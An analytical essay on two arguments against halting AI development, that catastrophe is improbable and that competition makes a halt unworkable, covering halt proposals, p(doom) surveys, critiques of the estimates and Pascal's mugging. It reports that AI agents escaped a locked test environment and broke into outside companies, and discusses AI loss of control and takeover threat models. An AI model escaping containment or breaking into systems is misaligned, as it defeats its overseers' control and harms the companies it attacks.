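# Should a small risk of AI catastrophe govern strategy, and can AI development be halted under competition?

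## The two arguments and the proposals they oppose

Several leading AI companies have said they mean to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Since 2023, researchers, public figures and campaigners have called on governments, or on the companies themselves, to stop short of it. They fear that people would lose control of such a system and that human extinction could follow. Opponents of a halt usually make one of two arguments. Some say that a catastrophe is too unlikely to govern strategy when a very good outcome is within reach. Others say that a halt cannot work because the companies and countries that carry on will overtake any that stop.

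Many people give both answers together. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, US President Donald Trump said the feared dangers "won't happen" and that slowing down would let China catch up. But the two answers rest on different facts. How dangerous AI is depends largely on the technology, while the prospects of a joint halt depend on what rival governments and companies would agree to and honor.

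### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The second case includes a world in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. People have different outcomes and dates in mind, so two people who both say "ten per cent" may be forecasting different things.

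Superintelligence has no settled definition. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a definition close to the one above and call it the least controversial available. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute matters to this dispute because it comes from chips, which inspectors can find and count.

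A pause is a stop meant to be temporary, a ban is a prohibition with no fixed end, and a halt can be either. Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, development of the most capable ("frontier") systems. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more exactly as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. The softer word has made the subject easier for company leaders to raise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a leading advocate of fast development, said in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

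The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a driver can take either of two roads to the airport. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes nine days in ten and 70 minutes when there is a jam, so its expected time is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25 minutes. A driver who only wants to save time over many trips takes the motorway. But if a jam means missing a flight, and the driver considers that as bad as a 300-minute drive, the sum becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 48 minutes. The back road is then the better choice, even though a jam is no more likely.

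### The arguments step by step

The argument from improbability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An existential catastrophe from AI is improbable.
2. Improbable outcomes should not dominate strategy.
3. A very good outcome is attainable, if only at modest odds.
4. So strategy should aim at the good outcome.

This form of the argument is meant for people who grant that the risk is above zero. Trump's "won't happen" denies that, so the second premise doesn't apply to his position. Landau-Taylor (2025) is closer to the intended audience. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, he rates the assumptions behind the extinction scenario from "pretty likely but not proven" down to "very unlikely but not disproven".

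Most of the dispute is over the second premise, which looks too strong as stated, since a one-in-ten chance of a traffic jam rightly decides the driver's route to the airport. A defender has to argue either that catastrophe is far less likely than one in ten or that very small probabilities should be treated differently. If the good outcome is also only modestly likely, the defender must also explain why we should pursue one unlikely outcome while disregarding another.

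The argument also needs the premise, which its users tend to leave out, that a halt would prevent the good outcome. Someone can want a splendid future with AI and still prefer to reach it ten years later. Whether a halt would prevent that future or only delay it depends on the kind of halt.

The argument from competition is shorter:

1. Whoever halts alone loses ground to rivals.
2. Rivals will not halt together, or would cheat if they agreed to.
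3. So calls for a halt cannot succeed.

Critics focus mostly on the first premise. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be right, but it is not an argument against a joint halt. Only the second premise rules out a joint halt, and it is a forecast of how governments and companies will behave. If that forecast is only probable, so is the failure of a halt, and "cannot" in the conclusion should be "probably will not".

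### Why neither argument needs the other

A person can believe that catastrophe is likely and still accept the argument from competition. Landau-Taylor writes that most of the coalition he criticises holds this view, regarding a forced halt as "desirable but impractical to achieve". A person can also coherently believe that Washington and Beijing could sign and enforce a treaty, but that AI isn't dangerous enough to justify one.

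Trump appears to accept both arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban, accept neither. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is harder to classify because he considers the danger serious enough to slow down for, but in November 2026 he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. "Infeasible" is the argument from competition. He considered a halt undesirable because of AI's great benefits, the danger of authoritarian states developing it first, and his belief that developers can build it safely.

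Either argument, if sound and complete, would be enough to defeat a proposed halt, so an advocate of halting has to answer both. A critic cannot use one argument to fix a flaw in the other. For example, proof that China would never sign a treaty would not be evidence that AI is safe.

The two arguments are still connected through what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states and find that halting serves each state's own interest once its fear of losing control of superintelligence is large enough relative to what it hopes to gain by winning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where their short answer to whether some nations would reject a ban is "Not if they understand the threat." So the more widely officials believe that catastrophe is improbable, the more likely they are to refuse to halt. Their decision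 depends on their own estimate of the risk, which could be too low or too high.

### The word "doomer"

Critics often call people who want a halt "doomers", a word that covers several positions. In the broadest sense, a doomer is anyone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify serious efforts to prevent it. That would include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, who in 2023 signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a narrower sense, a doomer is someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks extinction is very likely on the present course but still worth trying to prevent. Few people in the AI debate are fatalists who see no point in trying, which is what "doomer" often means in arguments about climate change.

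Landau-Taylor uses the word throughout his essay and apologises for it, writing that opponents coined it and that many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive. These people first called themselves advocates of "AI safety", then of "AI alignment", and gave up each name when people with smaller worries took it over. Many also object that the label makes them sound hostile to technology. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, hope that humanity's descendants will explore the stars.

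The label also conflates an estimate of the risk with a policy. Someone who puts the risk at a few per cent may favour a ban, while someone who puts it far higher may oppose one because they think it would fail.

### Four proposals

The earliest of the four is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. More than 30,000 people signed it, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit.

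The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that work on less powerful systems and the use of products already on the market would have continued. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. But their letter gave the pause only a minimum length and set no test for ending it.

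Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, ask for far more. In the *Resources for Chapter 13* that accompany their book, they call on humanity to "globally ban advanced AI development for a long period of time". In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they propose that member states prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and report any run above 10²² FLOP to a new international agency before it begins. They describe these numbers as guesses.

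They would also move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites under the agency's monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break the training limit quickly.

*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* adds a ban on research to the limits on chips, because people who study existing models could find ways to build dangerous systems with much less compute. *Can a technology really be stopped?* would allow today's chatbots and self-driving cars to stay. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* envisages a regime that lasts several decades rather than permanently. Its preferred way to end the regime is to use biotechnology to make human researchers clever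 enough to manage the step to superintelligence at the first attempt. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a fuller draft of a similar proposal.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as well as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

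This prohibition ends only when a condition is met, so it might last three years or for ever. The signatories did not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or when work on stronger ordinary systems becomes work on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty addresses the second question by treating any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

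The latest of the four documents is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces it in full. The employees published it a week after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By "automated" they mean that AI systems would do the research that improves AI.

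*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the proposed tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The proposal itself stops nothing, and the employees did not define what would make a slowdown necessary. Soares complained that the employees were "softpedaling" the danger. Zvi granted that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because it let people sign without sharing a view of the risk. The signatories' views differ widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

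None of the four documents calls for one company or country to halt alone. The warning about handing China an advantage applies better to a national law, to the extent that such a law binds only American developers. One example is the permanent ban on superintelligence in a US bill described in Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Applied to the four proposals, the argument from competition has to rely on its second premise, that rivals would refuse or cheat.

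That premise is most damaging to the global ban, which must hold for decades against unwilling states and improving methods. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves concede that "AI research progress probably can't be stopped completely". The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter asks much less of rivals, although the letter gave no method for checking compliance. "Pacing the Frontier" accepts that competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone, and gives this as the reason the tools are needed. To use the argument against it, a critic would have to maintain that no tools could ever make rivals trust one another.

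The argument from improbability is also stronger against proposals that put more of AI's benefits at risk. A six-month delay would sacrifice little even if the danger were imaginary. A ban of several decades could deprive many people now alive of whatever cures and wealth AI would have brought them. Under the Statement, the loss depends on how soon scientists agree, and a critic may fear that a stubborn minority could keep a safe technology off the market indefinitely. Building the tools to pace development would sacrifice almost nothing by comparison, so a person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could still support it as a precaution.

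## How probable a catastrophe is, and whether the estimates can guide policy

The argument from improbability assumes that AI is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability, and most of the evidence consists of estimates that researchers and forecasters give when asked. These range from about one in a thousand to more than one in two.

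### The main estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It has held four since 2016, inviting people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Its main question about catastrophe is how likely they think AI progress is to lead, with no time limit, to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the answers from October 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, gives those from the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026.

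The Forecasting Research Institute has asked narrower questions with dates attached. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various large risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call the tournament the most elaborate exercise of its kind, but they distrust its results.

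In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about the risk of a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's overall figures, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate figures for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute now also publishes forecasts by a group of AI models, and Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) includes some of these forecasts.

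| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By | Estimate (median, where people answered) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% | Kauk |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
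| AI experts, mid-2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2050 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI models, 2026 | About a billion people die | 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |

Two older estimates are often cited alongside these. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, later put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 4%.

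Researchers disagree widely, which the medians don't show. The middle 90% of their answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. In the December 2024 survey the mean was 18.3%. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers in that survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the two surveys, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift of opinion could have produced that change.

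The latest AI Impacts survey calls for caution because only about one in ten researchers responded (2,052 of the 19,874 contacted). If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results are too high. In 2023 the team found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but it could not check whether those who never replied held different opinions. Portfolio adds that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticizes how AI Impacts frames its question. Researchers do answer differently when the question is open. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That doesn't contradict the survey, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about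 something that is already happening.

### How much of the spread comes from the questions

Estimates of the risk from AI depend on which outcome is meant. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, although the terms mean different things. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability by 2100 was 0.38% for extinction from AI and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%.

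Estimates are much higher when smaller disasters count as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. The study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and for 18 of the risks the experts put the chance of one by 2030 above 10%. The institute's 2026 panel put the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030 at 0.3%.

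None of the questions about deaths measures existential risk exactly. The figures may overstate it, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, or understate it, because people could permanently lose control of their future without dying in large numbers.

The dates and conditions attached to an estimate also matter. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton called 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates from two other insiders.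 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, but only if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. Williams's figure assumes the absence of policies he may want, so it cannot be compared with an overall forecast.

People still disagree when they answer exactly the same question, so better definitions would not close the gap between them. In 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collected those estimates, later recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work through their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the worried group's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and the sceptical group's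 as 0.12%, a difference of more than 160 times.

"Improbable" is right if it only means less likely than not, since every median in the table is well below 50%. But the latest median among researchers is 10%, the same as the chance of a traffic jam that determined the driver's route to the airport. A defender of the argument who wants a far lower probability has to side with the superforecasters. Their estimates deserve some weight because people trained in forecasting have often beaten subject experts at prediction, but their record comes from questions that resolve within a few years.

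### The case against using the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates, whether high or low. In their view, a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a probability alone is not such a reason. They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they argue that none of them works for AI catastrophe.

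Inductive estimates of risk rely on past cases. A car insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no good reference class. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps determine whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

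Deducing a probability requires a trusted model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The closest attempts compare the computing power of machines with that of the human brain, but they rely on shaky assumptions and don't address whether AI can be controlled.

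The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. A forecaster who has often been right might ask to be trusted without showing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record cannot reveal errors about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and a second who is just as good, except that she never gives a number below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They ask how many forecasts it would take before the first forecaster's scores were clearly better.

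Her minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a share ε of all events falls below it. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, her average loss on those events is also of order ε, so the first forecaster's advantage averaged over all events is of order ε², or one part in ten thousand. Random variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the advantage takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, the other common rule, the advantage is of order ε³, and detecting it takes about a trillion forecasts.

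Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that published medians can become anchors for later guesses. A study by Kauk gives some evidence that a number can become conventional this way without anyone learning more about the risk. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human researchers. The models cited surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating what people have written.

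The two still hold this view. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* favours making society resilient to AI's harms over restricting AI's development. In 2026 they republished the earlier argument as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, writing that current estimates are "no more rigorous than the ones from 2024". They do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

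### Replies to the objection

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their criticism also weakens the argument from improbability, because "catastrophe is improbable" is itself an estimate. A critic who dismisses Hubinger's 10% as a guess cannot then rely on the superforecasters' 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this inconsistency by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a good principle for limiting what governments do to people, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

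A government that declines to estimate the risk also still has to make a choice. If it lets development continue, it accepts whatever the risk turns out to be, which is sensible only if the benefits justify that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. Such policies exist, and the pacing tools proposed in the employees' letter may be among them. But some decisions, such as whether to permit the next very large training run, are yes or no.

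One reader objected that the uncertainty counts against both sides. The essay says restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is a strong claim given its view that nobody can estimate that risk. The reader added that a policy should also be helpful if the risk is high. The thought experiment shows that a forecaster could exaggerate a tiny risk without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that the risk of AI catastrophe is tiny. If the true risk is 10%, a forecaster's refusal to go below 1% causes no error. The selection effects are better evidence of exaggeration, although nobody knows how large they are.

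Policymakers may not need a precise number. It may be enough to know that the risk is above some threshold, such as 1%. A commenter on Hanania's essay argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar responses. Many people who disagree about the number can agree that it exceeds 1%, but the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022 was below 1%, and so was the sceptical group's in the later project. The right threshold also depends on the policy, since a minor precaution can be worthwhile at a much lower risk than a ban of several decades. Whether a probability far below 1% should count at all is a separate dispute.

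Researchers' own estimates have not led them to agree on a policy. In December 2024, 34% wanted AI to progress faster over the next five years, 34% wanted it slower and 29% preferred the current pace. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though its sample and wording may differ from those of the earlier survey.

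A more serious difficulty is that most p(doom) figures don't specify what people will do about the danger. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers gave the example of an asteroid. If astronomers were certain to deflect it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but deflecting it would still be necessary. Commenters on Hanania's essay suspected that some optimistic forecasters assume governments will step in. If so, their low numbers are not a reason for governments to do nothing. To judge a policy, a government needs one estimate of the risk with the policy and another without it.

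### Estimating the risk from the ways of surviving

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, break the question into smaller ones. These philosophers describe four main ways in which humanity could survive:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
3. Extremely powerful AI appears, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
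4. Some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is the four chances of failure multiplied together. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Moderate disagreements about each chance of failure therefore produce large disagreements about the total, which may partly explain why experts' figures are so far apart.

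Cappelen and colleagues make each chance of failure conditional on the earlier ways of surviving having already failed, rather than relying on the convenient assumption of independence. This matters because one cause can defeat several ways of surviving. A fierce race between companies, for example, could prevent a ban and also leave developers too little time to make their systems safe. Suppose the first two ways each fail half the time, but the last two each fail 70% of the time once a ban has failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 12%, twice the earlier figure.

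Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk of catastrophe of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who is 80% confident that scientific barriers or a ban will hold must still be 75% confident that at least one of the other two ways of avoiding catastrophe will work to keep the risk down to 5%. To get the risk below 1% when all four are equally likely to work, a person must believe that each would succeed more than two times in three. That belief isn't absurd, but it demands more confidence than the claim that catastrophe is unlikely seems to require.

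Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to this method, because each of the four inputs is a judgement. The total also depends on how many ways of surviving one counts. Adding a fifth with even odds would halve the 6% to 3%. The figure isn't comparable with a forecast for 2100, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, over which scientific barriers are less likely to hold. They also count a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction. The method does let two people with different totals find out which step they disagree about.

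The second step creates a problem for anyone who argues both that catastrophe is unlikely and that competition makes a ban impossible. If a ban is impossible, that way of surviving is certain to fail, and the 6% probability of catastrophe rises to 0.5³, or 12.5%. Anyone who believes this must justify a low probability of catastrophe using only the other three ways of surviving.

The security incidents of 2026 are relevant mostly to the fourth step. The Los Angeles Times described the break-in by OpenAI's agents as partly what people who fear a catastrophe had long worried about. Sceptics in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* objected that claims of extinction are untestable and that making a deadly virus is a far harder, physical task.

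## When a small probability of a very large loss should count

The argument from improbability also assumes that improbable outcomes should not dominate strategy. Its defenders can point out that a person who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes is easy to exploit. If a large enough loss makes up for any improbability, anyone can get that person to pay by describing a large enough loss they could avoid. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Some critics, including Bram Cohen in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, think the case for AI safety work has the same form.

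People who dismiss AI risk are often unclear about what they are claiming. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* notes that they may think the risk is negligible, or that we should ignore it even though it isn't. Surveys and forecasts can help estimate the size of the risk, but whether to ignore a risk of a given size is a question about how to make decisions.

### Pascal's mugging

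Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned it into a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, in an alley and demands his wallet, but realises he has forgotten his gun and offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over the wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will come to his house tomorrow and pay him ten times as much.

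Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at those odds would return two wallets for one on average. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. So the mugger claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. From there the argument has four steps:

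1. Pascal values happy life in proportion to its length, with no upper limit. Two thousand happy days are worth twice as much to him as one thousand, and his wallet is worth one.
2. He cannot rule out that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however generous. He puts the probability at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.
3. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸.
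4. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days. After subtracting the one day that the wallet is worth, Pascal is 99 days ahead.

Pascal can find no mistake in this and hands over the wallet. A lower probability would not have saved him, because the mugger can promise more than 1/p happy days for any probability p that Pascal names. Only a probability of exactly zero would protect him, but then no evidence could convince him that the mugger was telling the truth. The argument doesn't depend on infinity, because every promise is finite.

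Pascal first thought that a bigger promise is harder to believe. That may still be right, and Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to it. If Pascal's confidence falls faster than the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. But Pascal gave up this defence when he named a single probability for every promise. To use it, he would need a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ for a promise of 10⁵⁰ days, and it is hard to see what could make anyone that certain the promise is false.

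Cohen worries more about what would happen if people paid. He imagines a world in which everyone gives in to con artists who claim to be aliens in need, until the planet produces almost nothing else. He would ask such a person for evidence, because whatever a con artist takes is no longer available for a real alien.

### Fanaticism and the alternatives

Anyone who thinks that Pascal should pay is close to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worth giving up for a large enough good, however small the chance of getting it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that an ε chance of V is better than v for certain. People who maximise expected value and set no limit on value have to accept this, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough.

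Wilkinson imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would spend the money on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. A fanatic prefers the physics even if the odds of success are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, although the donor would almost certainly be letting someone die for nothing.

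Wilkinson shares the intuition that fanaticism is wrong but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes suggest that a feeling that 1% is too small to matter is poor evidence in an argument about AI, though they don't show that fanaticism is true.

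Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers an unimaginable number of years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

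A fanatic accepts every swap and so prefers the last ticket to the first. Anyone who refuses a swap must believe that, at that point, no increase in the prize could make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. This means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if one option beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third.

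Fanaticism has problems beyond the alley and deathbed cases. The St Petersburg game gives a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. Suppose a fanatic holds tickets to two separate games of this kind. Whatever the first ticket wins, the fanatic would rather have the unplayed second ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before the first was played. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatic faces some version of this problem. Under modest further assumptions, a fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good.

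The simplest alternative is to ignore small probabilities. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One reason it gives is that people live only once. A gambler who plays a long shot often enough will eventually win, but nobody lives long enough for the most extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so long shots can succeed across all of them. That reply is weaker for extinction, which would happen to everyone at once, so other people's better luck could not offset it.

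A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome, because ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each less probable than any threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suggest an improved rule that ignores only the best and worst extremes of the possible outcomes. But under that rule, saving one life with a probability just above the threshold can be better than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

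A limit on value also stops the devil's swaps, because extra years eventually add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas test such a limit with a coin toss in which tails brings an hour of misery and heads brings 10¹⁰ happy years. Someone for whom 10¹⁰ years is already close to the limit would refuse to add one second of misery to tails in order to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years. How much good a person can do would also depend on how much good already exists in distant galaxies, because that determines how close the universe is to the limit.

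A limit is even harder to defend for losses, the subject of the dispute over AI. It would mean that, beyond some point, more suffering hardly makes things worse. Someone who believed this might refuse to exchange a risk of a vast catastrophe for a slightly higher risk of a far smaller one.

Every option has serious drawbacks, so a defender of the argument from improbability may reasonably reject fanaticism. But rejecting fanaticism doesn't show that AI risk is small enough to ignore. The defender still has to say roughly which probabilities are too small to count and give some reason to think the probability of AI catastrophe is one of them.

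### The probability of catastrophe and the difference made

People often argue that AI safety cannot be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks this argument relies on the wrong probability (*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, 2026).

He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, but the flip will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When the passer-by objects that this is a Pascal's mugging, the stranger answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

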